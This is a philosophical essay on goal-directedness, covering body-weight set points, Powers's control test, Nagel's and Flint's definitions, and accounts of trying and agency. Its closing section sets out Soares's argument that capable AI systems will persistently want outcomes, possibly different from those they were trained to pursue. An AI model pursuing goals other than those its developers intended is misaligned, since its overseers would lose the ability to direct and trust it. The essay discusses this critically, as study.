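The dispute about body weight extends to whether it is actively regulated at all. *Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues, 2011) traces the set-point model to a 1953 proposal by Kennedy. In this model, fat tissue sends a signal to the brain, which compares it with a target and adjusts eating and energy use to reduce the difference. The hormone leptin, discovered in 1994, is a plausible signal because fat cells produce it and the brain detects it. People with mutations that prevent them from making leptin are extremely hungry and obese.

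The settling-point model replaces the target with passive feedback between the body's energy stores and its expenditure. A bigger body generally uses more energy. If someone's intake stays at I and her expenditure at weight W is a + bW, her weight changes until the two are equal, at W = (I − a)/b. The mathematics is the same as for the room with a constant heater. The model has no target, yet if she diets for a month and then goes back to eating as before, she will return to her old weight.

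This undermines two popular arguments for a set-point. One is that people regain the weight they lose by dieting, which they would also do on the settling-point model. The other is that people match their energy intake to their expenditure so closely that a finely tuned mechanism must be at work. Speakman and colleagues calculate that an average middle-aged man in western Europe who gains half a kilogram in a year has eaten only 0.27 per cent more energy than he expended. But intake and expenditure also match at a settling point, because weight keeps changing until they do.

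The body's response to weight change is better evidence. After dieting or overfeeding, people's energy expenditure changes in a way that resists the change in weight. According to Speakman and colleagues, they lose or gain less, and return to their old weight faster, than a purely passive system would allow. Measuring energy expenditure is like measuring the heater's output instead of the room's temperature, and the results suggest active control.

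The main objection to a set-point for body weight is that so many people have become fatter since the 1980s. Defenders can say that the set-point has risen, and *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* suggests that chronic overeating may raise it. Speakman and colleagues object that if the value depends on our social class, our marriages and how much television we watch, "then it is not a 'set' point". That does not quite follow, because a set-point can be changed from outside and still be a set-point. The more serious problem is circularity, where we infer from someone's weight that her set-point has risen and then use the set-point to explain her weight. The system's own operation should not change its set-point. *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* gives a definition of this kind, on which the value stays the same until something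 readjusts it.

Another reply is that weight could rise without any change in the set-point. A proportional thermostat set to 20 °C lets a room warm from 18 °C to 19 °C in milder weather. Similarly, a control system that responds only weakly to weight gain would let people become heavier as food became cheaper and more plentiful. So rising obesity is evidence against tight control of weight, but not against every kind of set-point. The two replies lead to different predictions about someone who has gained ten kilograms. If her set-point has risen by that amount, her body should defend the new weight as it defended the old one. If her set-point hasn't changed, her body should show some active resistance to the extra weight, such as a reduced appetite, even though her weight is stable.

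Obese people usually have plenty of leptin, and injections of it reduce weight much less than one would expect if it were the main signal to a set-point. Leptin also responds to meals within hours or days, while any regulation of weight seems to happen over weeks or months. Speakman and colleagues compare this to a thermostat whose sensor somebody keeps splashing with hot and cold water. Such a system might work if it averaged the signal over a long enough time, but someone would have to show that the brain does this.

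The dual intervention point model is a compromise, which Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018) describe in *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* as two set-points with a settling point between them. Weight depends on circumstances between an upper and a lower limit, and the body actively resists only changes beyond those limits. This would explain why people's weight can drift for years and why the drift may stop. Thermoregulation similarly has a range of temperatures between the thresholds for different responses. However, Müller and colleagues find no consensus about which model is right, and they report that observational studies of large populations don't provide consistent evidence that biology controls human weight at all.

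### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Biologists rarely know in advance what an animal regulates, let alone how. The engineer William Powers developed a theory, now known as perceptual control theory, and a method for finding out. He published the theory with Robert Clark and Robert McFarland in 1960 and set it out at length in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973).

The central claim of Powers's perceptual control theory is that organisms vary their actions to control what they perceive. Cziko explains this in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* with the example of a car's cruise control. The device measures only the car's speed, so it can't detect hills, headwinds or a trailer, but it compensates for all of them by changing the fuel supply. We can predict from its setting how long a journey will take, but not how much fuel the car will burn, because that varies with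 every disturbance. Powers thought that psychologists who described behaviour as a series of responses to stimuli were studying the actions that vary, like the fuel supply, instead of the perceptions that organisms control.

Powers also thought that organisms differ from machines in where their set-points come from. A driver sets the cruise control from outside, but nobody can set the driver's own target speed in the same way. If her passenger asks her to slow down, she may speed up to annoy him. Powers proposed that reference signals in organisms come from other control systems higher up in a hierarchy. A system concerned with arriving on time, for example, might raise the reference for speed when she is late. This explains where many set-points come from, but the references at the top must have some other source.

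We can't directly observe an organism's references, so Powers devised a test to identify them. The experimenter guesses which variable the organism might control and predicts how a disturbance would change it if nothing opposed the change. She then applies the disturbance, gently enough not to overwhelm the organism. If the variable changes as predicted, her guess was wrong. If it hardly changes because the organism's actions cancel the disturbance, she has evidence of control. She then tests similar variables to find the one the organism protects best, and estimates the reference from the value at which the organism holds it. She should also check that the organism can sense the variable and that control fails when she blocks the sensing.

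The test is better than looking for whatever stays constant. Mitchell and colleagues describe a vacuum flask of water standing in a bath whose temperature a thermostat regulates. The temperature of the water in the flask varies less than that of the bath because the flask is insulated, so an observer looking for constancy might conclude that the apparatus regulates the flask. If she puts ice in the bath, the heater comes on at once, but ice in the flask has no direct effect on the heater. The lamp experiments on plankton work in the same way.

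The result depends, though, on what we predict would happen without control. Suppose we test the room with the constant heater as the outside temperature rises from 0 °C to 10 °C. An experimenter who doesn't know about the iced pipes will predict a rise of ten degrees, observe a rise of one, and conclude that something is controlling the temperature. One who knows about the pipes will predict the one-degree rise and have no reason to infer control. Looking for a sensor would correct the first experimenter's mistake, but we still wouldn't know whether a system has a reference signal, because the tank with floats would pass every part of the test without one.

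The estimate of the reference can be wrong too. On the freezing day the thermostat holds the room at 18 °C, so the test would give 18 °C as its reference. We can do better by also recording the heater's output, which is 18 degrees per hour at 18 °C and 9 at 19 °C. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 20 °C, which is a better estimate of the reference.

Powers's simulations raise the same difficulty about people. In one task, a participant uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with a moving target. The model subtracts the perceived distance between cursor and target from a reference distance, and moves the cursor at a speed proportional to the result. It reproduces a participant's movements to within about 4 per cent of their range. This is an impressive fit for so simple a model, but the reference distance in this task is zero. Subtracting the perceived distance from zero only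 reverses its sign, so a model with no reference signal would fit exactly as well if it moved the cursor towards the target at a speed proportional to the perceived distance.

We could ask the participant to hold the cursor two centimetres above the target instead. If she can, and then resists disturbances around the new position, something in her must have changed so that she now defends that distance. Her movements would be the same whether the change was in a reference signal, as Powers thought, or in how she sees the distance, so that two centimetres above the target now counts as level with it.

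## Can a goal be defined by behaviour alone?

On the system-property view, goals depend on what a system does, so someone who holds it can stay out of the argument about whether the body contains a reference signal. If the body keeps returning to about 37 °C despite cold weather and exercise, then on this view it has that temperature as a goal, whichever mechanism brings it back. Gerd Sommerhoff published a version of the view in 1950, Richard Braithwaite in 1953, and Ernest Nagel in 1961 and again in 1977. As Tugby explains, the view is reductive. It defines goal-directedness without referring to goals or purposes, so biologists can keep talking about goals without adding to the ordinary causes they already accept.

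### Plasticity and persistence

The definition has two parts. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it stays on course for the outcome by compensating for disturbances within some range. Tugby's example is a falcon that flies to its prey wherever we release it in a field, and changes course if the prey moves or something gets in the way.

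In Nagel's example, the system that regulates the water content of the blood is both plastic and persistent. Bedau describes in *Goal-directed systems and the good* how the kidneys remove water from the blood while the muscles supply it. If someone drinks a pint of water, her kidneys remove more and her muscles release less. If she sweats, the opposite happens. The system is plastic because her blood returns to about 90 per cent water from above or below. It is persistent because the changes in her kidneys and muscles have the right size and direction to offset what she drinks or sweats.

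Nagel also stated the idea more formally. Let x be the rate at which the kidneys remove water, y the rate at which the muscles release it, and w the rate at which it enters from elsewhere, which is negative when she sweats. The water content holds steady only if

x = y + w.

Suppose w rises by 5 units, which by itself would move the blood away from 90 per cent. Nagel calls a change like this rise in w a primary variation. The body can compensate by raising x by 5, lowering y by 5, or raising x by 3 and lowering y by 2. A system is "directively organised" with respect to a state if, for some range of primary variations, its parts change so that it stays in that state or returns to it. The wider the range, the more directively organised the system is.

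This definition doesn't mention goals, and we can often apply it by putting the system in different situations and seeing where it ends up, without looking inside. It is also the account of goals that Nagel's theory of functions needed.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl passes the same test. We can release it anywhere on the side, or flick it as it rolls, and it still comes to rest at the bottom. Bedau says the same of a pendulum in gusts of wind and of nearly everything else that settles into an equilibrium. Hardly anyone thinks the marble has the goal of reaching the bottom. Nagel accepted that if such cases counted, nearly every process would be goal-directed, and the term would no longer distinguish some processes from others.

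He therefore also required the variables governing the system to be "orthogonal", or independent. Within limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. He illustrated this with a steam engine and its Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that the engine spins. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. If we disconnect the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms in any position, because no law of nature links the two. The marble does not meet this requirement, because its weight and the slope allow only one restoring force when it is two centimetres up the side.

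Bedau tries several ways of making the requirement precise and finds that none of them separates marbles from kidneys. Requiring at least two independent variables to govern the system isn't enough, because gravity and temperature both govern a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, and the pendulum has no more of a goal than before. Requiring two independent restoring forces would include the blood, which both kidneys and muscles restore, but also a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath. If we add that the two forces must be coordinated, we exclude the magnetic pendulum but also the blood, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood and not to each other. We also can't require the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing ones, because the two match in a system that compensates well.

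The last version of Nagel's account of goal-directed behaviour allows the values of a system's variables to be correlated as long as the system's own structure causes the correlation, as the linkage does between an engine and its governor. Bedau replies that a bowl with a marble in it is a structure too, since the marble no longer rolls back to the bottom if we slice off the bowl's sides.

A governor takes time to respond, so even when it is connected, the position of the arms can be briefly out of step with the engine's speed. But a faster governor would regulate the engine better, so it would be strange if removing the delay entirely also removed the goal.

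We could also exclude the marble by requiring negative feedback that works through something like a sensor, with which the system detects a variable and adjusts its output. The sensor is needed because the marble already has negative feedback in the broad sense, since moving it up the side causes a force that moves it back down. This requirement would still admit the water tank with two floats, which detect the level and open the valves. Someone who was sure that the marble had no goal may not want to say that the tank has one.

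Tugby asks why we shouldn't accept that the marble is goal-directed, though much less so than a homing missile. The marble returns to the bottom only from inside the bowl, and it can't get round an obstacle. He cites Babcock (2023), *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, as a recent defence of goal-directedness in things that aren't alive. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, Nagel's worry that the concept is superfluous is less serious. Everything has a temperature, but the concept of temperature is still useful because some things are hotter than others. However, if goal-directedness is everywhere, learning that a bacterium has some tells us very little, and we would still want to know whether the bacterium differs from the marble in more than degree.

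### Optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so if something perturbs it on the way. Flint's examples include a ball in a valley and a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the program corrects the 3 and still arrives at 1.414.

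The definition does exclude some things. If we move one of the balls rolling on a billiard table, they will probably all come to rest somewhere different, so they have no target that survives the perturbation. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water also starts there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If a drop gets out, it has no tendency to go back.

The ball in the valley counts, but only as a weak case. It still reaches the bottom if we change its position or speed, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. If we add a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier. The system is then robust to more kinds of perturbation but more fragile in some respects, because cutting one wire might disable the robot. Flint thinks a continuous range of cases connects the two systems. The robot also makes the system easy to retarget.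 Changing a few cells of the robot's memory might make it carry the ball to the top of the hill instead, whereas no microscopic change to the ball and the valley would generally have such an effect.

Flint applies the definition to a whole physical system, not to an agent within it. This avoids having to decide which part does the optimising, a question that may have no answer for a growing tree. But it also means that the definition doesn't identify whose goal the target is. If we shut a hungry cat and a mouse in a room, the pair will tend towards a state in which the mouse is dead, from almost any starting positions and even with furniture in the way. The mouse is as much a part of this system as the cat, but its death is not its goal. Flint doesn't claim that every part of an optimising system shares a goal. He treats goal-directed agents as a special kind of optimising system, one that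 doesn't include trees. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* reports that researchers who study the foundations of agency have no generally accepted formal definition even for the wider class.

### The goal that is never reached

Nagel and Flint identify a system's goal by where the system tends to end up, which can pick out the wrong goal when the system is faulty. Suppose a disease made someone's kidneys and muscles hold her blood at 85 per cent water and correct every departure from that level. We would say they were failing to keep it at 90 per cent. But the system is now plastic and persistent with respect to 85 per cent, so by the definition 85 per cent is its goal. Bedau makes this point about defective systems in general.

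Defining a goal by behaviour is harder still when the system never reaches any goal. A homing missile that chases a decoy was still aimed at the aircraft. One could reply that we attribute that goal to the missile because others of its kind have hit their targets. The reply doesn't work for chemists who spend years looking for an element that doesn't exist, because nobody has ever found it and there can't be several routes to something that isn't there. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called theories like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories because they make no provision for failure.

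The philosopher Israel Scheffler considered what would happen if Braithwaite dropped the requirement that the system reach its goal. We would naturally say that a cat crouching in front of a mousehole is after a mouse, even if nothing comes out. But its behaviour is equally consistent with its being after a bird or a bowl of cream, since it gets none of them. If having a goal consists in behaving in a certain way, the problem is more than our inability to tell what the cat wants, because nothing about the cat makes one of the three its goal.

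The cat's past might help narrow this down. If it has caught a mouse at this hole every night for a week, it is probably waiting for another. But a kitten at its first mousehole has no such record, and even an experienced mouser might be crouching there tonight because the floor is warm.

### What the cat would do

The obvious repair is to count what the cat *would* do as well as what it does. Nagel himself says that if more water had entered the blood, the kidneys would have responded differently. Applied to the cat, the proposal is that

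the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if, were a mouse to appear, the cat would catch it by persistent means.

The phrase "by persistent means" is meant to ensure that the cat would adjust to what the mouse did, for example by chasing it if it ran. The proposal is still reductive, because it doesn't mention what the cat wants. It also seems to give the right answer when the hole is empty, since what the cat would do doesn't depend on whether a mouse is there.

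Tugby argues that the proposal fails because of problems already known from similar definitions of dispositions. On one such definition, something is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. These definitions face three kinds of counterexample, each of which has a counterpart for goals.

In one kind, the disposition disappears as soon as we test it. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if we touched it. Similarly, suppose that if a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would immediately offer the cat salmon, which it much prefers, and the cat would forget the mouse. So the cat would not catch a mouse if one appeared, even though it is waiting for one now.

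The philosopher David Lewis suggested solving this problem for dispositions by stipulating that the thing keeps the relevant internal properties for long enough. Similarly, we could ask what the cat would do if a mouse appeared and the cat's relevant internal state stayed the same. This deals with the salmon, but we have to say which internal state is relevant. If we choose the cat's desire for a mouse, we are defining the goal in terms of something very like a goal. If we choose a brain state instead, we avoid that circularity but no longer define the goal by behaviour alone.

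In another kind of counterexample, something outside the object interferes while nothing inside it changes. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a runaway chain reaction, but it won't do so if someone has inserted boron rods to absorb the radiation. Tugby's parallel case, adapted from an example by Douglas Ehring, is a bird of prey that is trying to kill. Its prey casts unusual shadows that disorientate the bird, so the bird always misses slightly and only wounds. So it is false that the bird would kill its prey if it met some, and Lewis's stipulation doesn't help because nothing inside the bird has changed.

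A defender could weaken the proposal to require only that the animal would follow its target wherever the target went. Then a cat behind a pane of glass could still be after a mouse. But suppose shadows make a bird strike half a metre to the left of its prey every time. Its movements would follow that point, so on the weaker proposal the point, rather than the prey, would be its target.

The example stipulates that the bird's goal is to kill, but a behaviourist needn't accept this. If the bird flew away contentedly after wounding each animal, we might well conclude that its goal was to wound. Such a stipulation is harder to reject for a person, because an archer whose arrows always land to the left of the target still knows what she was aiming at.

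In the remaining kind of counterexample, the outcome would occur for the wrong reason. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but makes an annoying noise when struck. A man nearby hates the noise and would tear the dish apart if he heard it, so the dish would break if struck. This brings back Scheffler's bowl of cream. If a bowl of cream appeared, the cat would persistently pursue it and get it. The reasoning that gave the cat the goal of catching a mouse therefore also implies that it is now crouching to get cream.

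We can reply that crouching would help the cat catch a mouse but not get cream, which it could reach just as easily standing up. So we could require that the cat's present behaviour make the outcome more likely. This may exclude the cream, but it doesn't exclude the bird, because crouching is also good preparation for pouncing on a bird. The requirement also fails when an animal does something useless for the sake of its goal. If the cat sits and miaows at the hole, it will probably frighten the mouse away, but it could still be after the mouse.

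### Unless something prevents it

A behavioural definition might deal with at least the salmon and the shadows by adding that the cat would catch the mouse, and the bird would kill its prey, unless something prevented it. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered a clause of this kind in 1976 as a repair to Braithwaite's theory. Under this clause, the behaviour would have led to the outcome if there had been no obstacles and no essential condition had been missing.

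The clause is informative only if we know what counts as an obstacle. We can't list every obstacle, because indefinitely many things could distract a cat or save a mouse. If we instead count anything that would keep the outcome from occurring, the definition is empty. A stone lying by the mousehole would catch any mouse that appeared if nothing kept it from doing so, because the absence of an essential condition counts as an obstacle, and we would therefore have to imagine away the stone's lack of legs. The definition is therefore true of every object, for any outcome.

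Adding "provided that its goal doesn't change" to a behavioural definition of a goal makes the definition circular, because it uses the word we are trying to define. Adding "in ideal conditions" seems to lead to the same problem. Tugby discusses both conditions with another of Scheffler's examples, a dog shut in a cave and pawing at the door. The dog wants to get out, but if someone opened the door it would feel the bitter cold and decide to stay. To exclude this case as not ideal, we have to explain what is wrong with a freezing day, and the explanation seems to be that it would make the dog give up its goal.

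Ryan Wasserman and David Manley made a more promising suggestion about dispositions, that something is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which it is struck. This resembles Flint's large basin of attraction in that one exception doesn't matter. We could say that the cat is after a mouse if it would catch one in a suitable proportion of the cases in which one appeared. An owner with salmon at the ready is unusual, so the salmon no longer matters. But Tugby notes that critics worry about triviality here as well, presumably because someone has to say which proportion is suitable. The suggestion also makes the cream more of a problem, because mice often escape, so the cat would get the cream in a higher proportion of cases than it would catch a mouse.

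Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that no definition of this sort could succeed. Plasticity and persistence can also still be evidence of a goal, despite the counterexamples. If a mouse appears and the cat ignores it, we learn something about what the cat was doing, even if we can imagine cases where the inference would be wrong.

They do, however, raise the question of whether the cat is after a mouse because it would catch one if one appeared, or would catch one because it is after a mouse. The second explanation seems much more natural, but a reductive theory needs the first.

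### Goals as powers

Tugby holds that having a goal is a real property of a system, which explains how the system would behave but can't be defined in terms of that behaviour. He suggests that this property is a power. A glass that nobody ever drops still has the power to break, and that power is *for* breaking even if the glass never breaks. In the same way, a cat's state can be directed at catching a mouse even if no mouse appears, so goals that are never achieved pose no special problem. Tugby still uses plasticity and persistence to describe which powers count as goal-directed. They are the powers that a complex system can exercise from many starting points (plasticity) and despite obstacles (persistence).

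It may seem mysterious that a glass could be "directed" at anything. George Molnar thought that powers are directed in the same way as thoughts, and that both can be directed at things that don't exist. Tugby objects that this would give even electrons intentional states, and that we can think about something without tending to bring it about. He prefers Nick Kroll's view that directedness at an end is basic. For Kroll, being disposed to break when struck simply *is* being in a state directed at the end of breaking when struck. Alexander Bird, reviewing Tugby's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, agrees with him in rejecting Molnar's account.

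This probably doesn't help with the cat. While it crouches, the cat has the power to catch mice, to catch birds and to find its way to cream, and we want to know which of these powers it is exercising. Kroll says that when something activates a disposition, either the outcome follows at once or a process directed at that outcome begins. So we could say that the crouching is part of a process that began when the smell of mouse activated the cat's power to catch mice. This answer is plausible because it identifies what triggered the crouching, but a theorist who didn't believe in irreducible powers could use that information just as well.

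Tugby mentions two further difficulties himself. First, if a little plasticity and persistence is enough, then most or even all powers will be goal-directed, including the marble's. Second, some goals are impossible to achieve. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, which mathematicians later proved can't be done. These people had the goal, but it is hard to see how they could have had a power to achieve it.

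### Looking inside

Okasha draws a different lesson from the same failures. He allows that counterfactuals might help settle what a system's goal is, but thinks it better to stop trying to define goals by behaviour and to look inside the system. Nagel had resisted this because we usually judge that something has a goal by watching it, without knowing anything about its internal workings. Okasha replies that how we find out whether a process is goal-directed is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. We usually recognise water without testing its chemical composition, for example, even though being H₂O is what makes it water.

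Okasha also argues that plasticity and persistence don't fit people very well. Someone may take up the piano in January, miss a few lessons and stop in March. She hasn't persisted, and her body regulates the water in her blood much more reliably than she ever pursued the piano. Yet people are among the clearest examples of things with goals. Okasha thinks we include them because they have the goal in mind, not because their behaviour resembles the regulation of blood. A defender of the system-property view could say that she persisted for a while between January and March, and that her goal then changed. But the defender needs something other than the behaviour that stopped to say when it changed.

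We can look inside a system without assuming what we will find there. Mayr expected a program, mostly a genetic one, that guides the process to its end. Okasha thinks this is at best a metaphor, because when and how genes act often depends on conditions outside them. He favours a representation of the goal, but much else inside a system might distinguish one goal from another.

In the cat's case, we could look for what made it settle by the hole and what would make it pounce. We might find a mechanism that responds to any small moving thing and is now ready to make the cat pounce on the first one that appears. That would rule out the cream as the cat's goal, but we still couldn't say whether the goal was the mouse or the bird. We might have to accept that it is no more specific than catching a small moving thing.

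## What does trying add to a tendency towards a result?

A cat waiting at a mousehole is trying to catch something, even if we can't say what. A marble rolling down the side of a bowl also tends towards a result, but it isn't trying to do anything. Trying seems to have three features that a mere tendency can lack: someone who tries can fail, what would count as success doesn't depend on what actually happens, and the trying belongs to the whole person or animal. A woman may try to swallow a pill, for example, but it would be odd to say that her throat is trying.

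### A thermostat with a broken heater

If the heaters break on a night when it is 0 °C outside, the room with the thermostat that supplies nine degrees per hour of heating for each degree below 20 °C cools to 0 °C, and so does the room with the iced pipes. In the first room, the thermostat still signals for 180 degrees per hour of heating, though the heater supplies none. In the second, nothing corresponds to 20 °C any longer, and 0 °C is just the temperature at which the room now settles.

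If failing means only falling short of a standard that the breakdown doesn't change, the broken thermostat has failed, because its dial is still set to 20. For a system to count as trying, it doesn't seem enough that failure also makes some difference to it, as it does to a woman who finds that her keys aren't in her coat. Some boilers show a warning light when they fail to ignite, and it would be strange if adding a warning light turned a regulator into something that tries.

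It is harder to say whether any trying belongs to the whole system. The device on the wall measures the temperature and closes the switch as it should, and only the heater is faulty. If a patient tries to move her legs and finds that they are paralysed, we say that *she* tried, although the fault is in a nerve. In the heating system, nothing seems to determine whether the heater is part of what tries or only equipment it uses.

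### An event in every action

The psychologist William James described a patient who had lost the feeling in his arm. If the patient closed his eyes and tried to raise the arm while someone held it down, he was astonished to open his eyes and find that it hadn't moved. It is natural to say that he at least tried to raise it. The philosophers Brian O'Shaughnessy and Jennifer Hornsby, who both published books on action in 1980, hold that trying occurs whenever anyone acts. If nobody is holding the arm, the trying causes it to rise. Hornsby identifies the action with the trying, so on her view raising one's arm is an event inside the body that causes the arm to go up.

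One objection is that we don't normally say that people try to do easy things. O'Shaughnessy answers by appealing to an onlooker who doubts that the person will succeed. Suppose a woman puts her key in a lock that her neighbour believes is jammed. He says, "She's going to try to open it", and the door opens at once. What he said was true. His doubts made no difference to what she did, so she would have been trying even if nobody had doubted that she would succeed. Without such doubts, saying that she tried would be misleading but not false.

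Even if this is right, it may not follow that trying is a separate event. David-Hillel Ruben, who wrote the 1995 article *Mental Overpopulation and the Problem of Action*, has since analysed trying with a conditional. Roughly, to say that someone tried to raise her arm is to say that she would have raised it if nothing had prevented her. This avoids adding an extra event to every action. But we have seen that a stone by a mousehole would catch mice if nothing prevented it, so the analysis has to assume from the start that its subject is an agent.

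O'Shaughnessy doesn't think that trying requires an intention. Someone may move her tongue around her mouth with no purpose and without noticing, which he calls a sub-intentional act and counts as trying. Hornsby, by contrast, counts something as an action only if the person does it intentionally under some description.

Neither of them would say that a thermostat tries. Yet its switch also closes whether or not the heater works, and this causes heating if the heater does work. So trying takes more than an inner event that normally causes the result, and we need to know what makes the event something the agent does. Theories on which mental states cause our actions face the same difficulty. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* asks how the whole agent can count as performing movements caused by mental states, which are only part of the agent. It answers with an account of the norms that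 apply to things that move themselves.

### The spider and the strings

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argues that acting differs from being moved because the agent guides the movement while it is happening. He thought philosophers had been wrong to look for the difference in the causes that come before the movement. A spider walking along the ground moves its legs. It isn't walking if a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them, even if they move in the same pattern and take the spider to the same place.

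The boy might even be skilful enough to lift the legs over a pebble, or to pull the spider back when the wind blows it sideways. Its movement would then be plastic and persistent, but the spider wouldn't be trying to get anywhere, because all the adjustments would come from the boy. So trying seems to require that the agent make the adjustments itself.

Frankfurt calls a movement purposive if its course would adjust to compensate for interference. When a person's pupils widen in dim light, the movement is purposive in this sense, but it isn't an action, because she doesn't guide it. A person can guide a movement without intervening in it. A driver coasting downhill may leave the controls alone because he is satisfied with his speed and direction, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to brake or steer. Similarly, the cat may be doing something while it keeps perfectly still.

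Frankfurt argues that because the contrast between acting and being moved applies to spiders, we can't explain it with concepts that don't apply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar but more modest point: the spider directly controls its legs, and their movements have an aim for the spider itself. The lecture slides *Don’t Spiders Have Intentions?* raise the objection that spiders have intentions too. They quote the philosopher Denis Buehler, who thinks that spiders very likely lack conceptual intentions, but that many animals without them still control what they do flexibly. This leaves room for simpler intentions. Hurley, for example, holds that an animal can have reasons of its own that it hasn't conceptualised, and that what it perceives explains what it does only in combination with what it intends. If she is right, Frankfurt's example shows that trying doesn't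 require concepts, but the spider might still need some representation of where it is going.

Defenders of causal theories can accept that guidance matters and say that intentions do the guiding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers of action now give intentions an irreducible role in starting and guiding what we do. But having the right content isn't enough. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief have caused exactly what he wanted, yet he didn't try to drop the man. Aguilar (2021) holds that causal theorists must correctly identify which intentions are the sources of guidance, and must recognise that the content of those intentions is of limited help in identifying a guided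 action. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, goes further and concludes that we should abandon causal theories and start from the intuition that control identifies agency.

Control must involve more than the ability to intervene, though. Critics of guidance theories describe a physiotherapist who moves a patient's arm up and down. The patient could stop this at any moment, but she isn't moving the arm herself. Requiring her to intend the movement isn't enough, because she could intend it and still leave all the work to the physiotherapist. Perhaps her own motor system has to produce the movement, but then we need to say why that system's work counts as hers when the widening of her pupils doesn't.

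Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod (1998) asked people to draw a straight line to a target with a stylus, but hid their hands and showed them only the line on a screen. On some trials the computer bent the line, and people corrected for small deviations without noticing that their hands were no longer moving straight ahead. So guidance doesn't require awareness of the adjustments. It may still require an intention, because the adjustments were corrections only relative to the target that people meant to reach.

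Frankfurt's distinction is also hard to apply to the thermostat. We can contrast a person with the reflex that controls her pupils because there is much more to her than the reflex, but a thermostat consists of little more than its sensor, dial and switch. We could conclude that the adjustments these parts make are the thermostat's own, or that the question of ownership doesn't arise because there is nothing beyond the parts for the adjustments to belong to. Frankfurt's examples don't settle which conclusion is right.

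### Movements of the whole animal

In his account of primitive agency, Tyler Burge (2009, 2010) explains in more detail when a movement belongs to the whole animal. According to Pollon's *Agency in the Natural World* (2019), Burge grounds action in "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism, issuing from the individual's central behavioral capacities". Burge intends this as a guide and relies mainly on examples. He counts swimming, eating and mating as actions, sneezing and shivering as passive behaviour, and a muscle spasm as not the animal's behaviour at all.

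A woman with a fever shivers and pulls up the blankets. Both warm her, but on Burge's account only pulling up the blankets is an action, because shivering is a peripheral process that her central capacities don't normally coordinate. If Burge is right, we can know which variable her body controls without knowing whether she is trying to control it.

Burge denies that action requires an intention or any representation of an aim. He thinks primitive agency evolved before representation and extends to single-celled organisms such as the paramecium. When a paramecium eats, it turns its whole body so that its gullet faces the food. Burge counts this turning as an action, but not the passage of proteins through the paramecium's membrane.

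Pollon objects that we can't tell what "central" means in such an organism. In animals with a central nervous system, central processes are roughly those the nervous system controls. The nearest equivalent in a paramecium might be its nucleus, but a cell's nucleus helps regulate virtually everything the cell does, so on this reading every behaviour would be an action. We could instead look for whatever directly controls swimming. In many algae, sensors in the cell membrane let charged particles into the cell, and these change the beat of the appendages that propel it. The nucleus has no direct part in this. Pollon concludes that Burge's account is trivial, because we can interpret it to fit any theory of action, including those Burge rejects.

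This seems too harsh. The paramecium has to turn its body and open its gullet together to eat, so its eating involves coordination even if no part of the cell controls the others. But the processes that divide a cell in two are also coordinated, and without a better account of coordination we have only Burge's examples to rely on.

Pollon's alternative doesn't require representation either. On his view, the most basic agents move themselves towards the best overall place to be, given needs that often compete. For example, *Daphnia pulex*, a tiny crustacean that moves up and down each day like Wright's plankton, uses several kinds of sensory information to balance its needs. No single need explains where it goes, which gives us a reason to attribute the movement to the whole animal. An ordinary thermostat, by contrast, has only one quantity to correct. But balancing competing influences can't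 be enough to make something an agent, since a weight hanging between two springs also comes to rest where their pulls balance. Pollon excludes the weight by requiring the organism to move *itself*, so his account still depends on a distinction between moving and being moved.

Some biologists would object to any talk of agency in single cells. *Biological agency* argues that current biology doesn't support the claim that all organisms have a kind of agency that neither physiology nor natural selection can explain. Burge doesn't need that claim, because a turn could be something the whole cell does even if charged particles moving through a membrane completely explain how it happens, just as contracting muscles explain how an arm rises.

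### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares proposed that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviourist sense" if it causes that outcome from a wide range of starting points and despite a wide variety of obstacles, regardless of how it produces this behaviour. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays wants checkmate in this sense. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to talk as though it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. Soares makes no claim about inner states, so wanting of this kind requires neither an intention nor a represented aim. He in effect defines a desire by the pursuit of a goal, which reverses Woodfield's approach of modelling goals on desires.

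Soares uses the definition to argue that an AI system can't become good at long, difficult tasks without wanting things. Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles, and a system that drifted off towards something else after each one would rarely finish. He calls this almost a tautology. The argument is a useful reminder that competence at such tasks requires persistence, but it can't show that a persistent system has anything more like a desire. He also claims, with less argument, that the outcome a system pursues needn't be the one people trained it to pursue. He compares this to evolution, which gave our ancestors wants that helped them to reproduce, though their descendants invented contraception.

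Under this definition, succeeding through a run of luck isn't wanting. A machine that dials 417 on every safe might open its first ten because they all happen to have that combination. It wouldn't have opened them if their owners had chosen other numbers, so it doesn't reach the outcome from a wide range of starting points.

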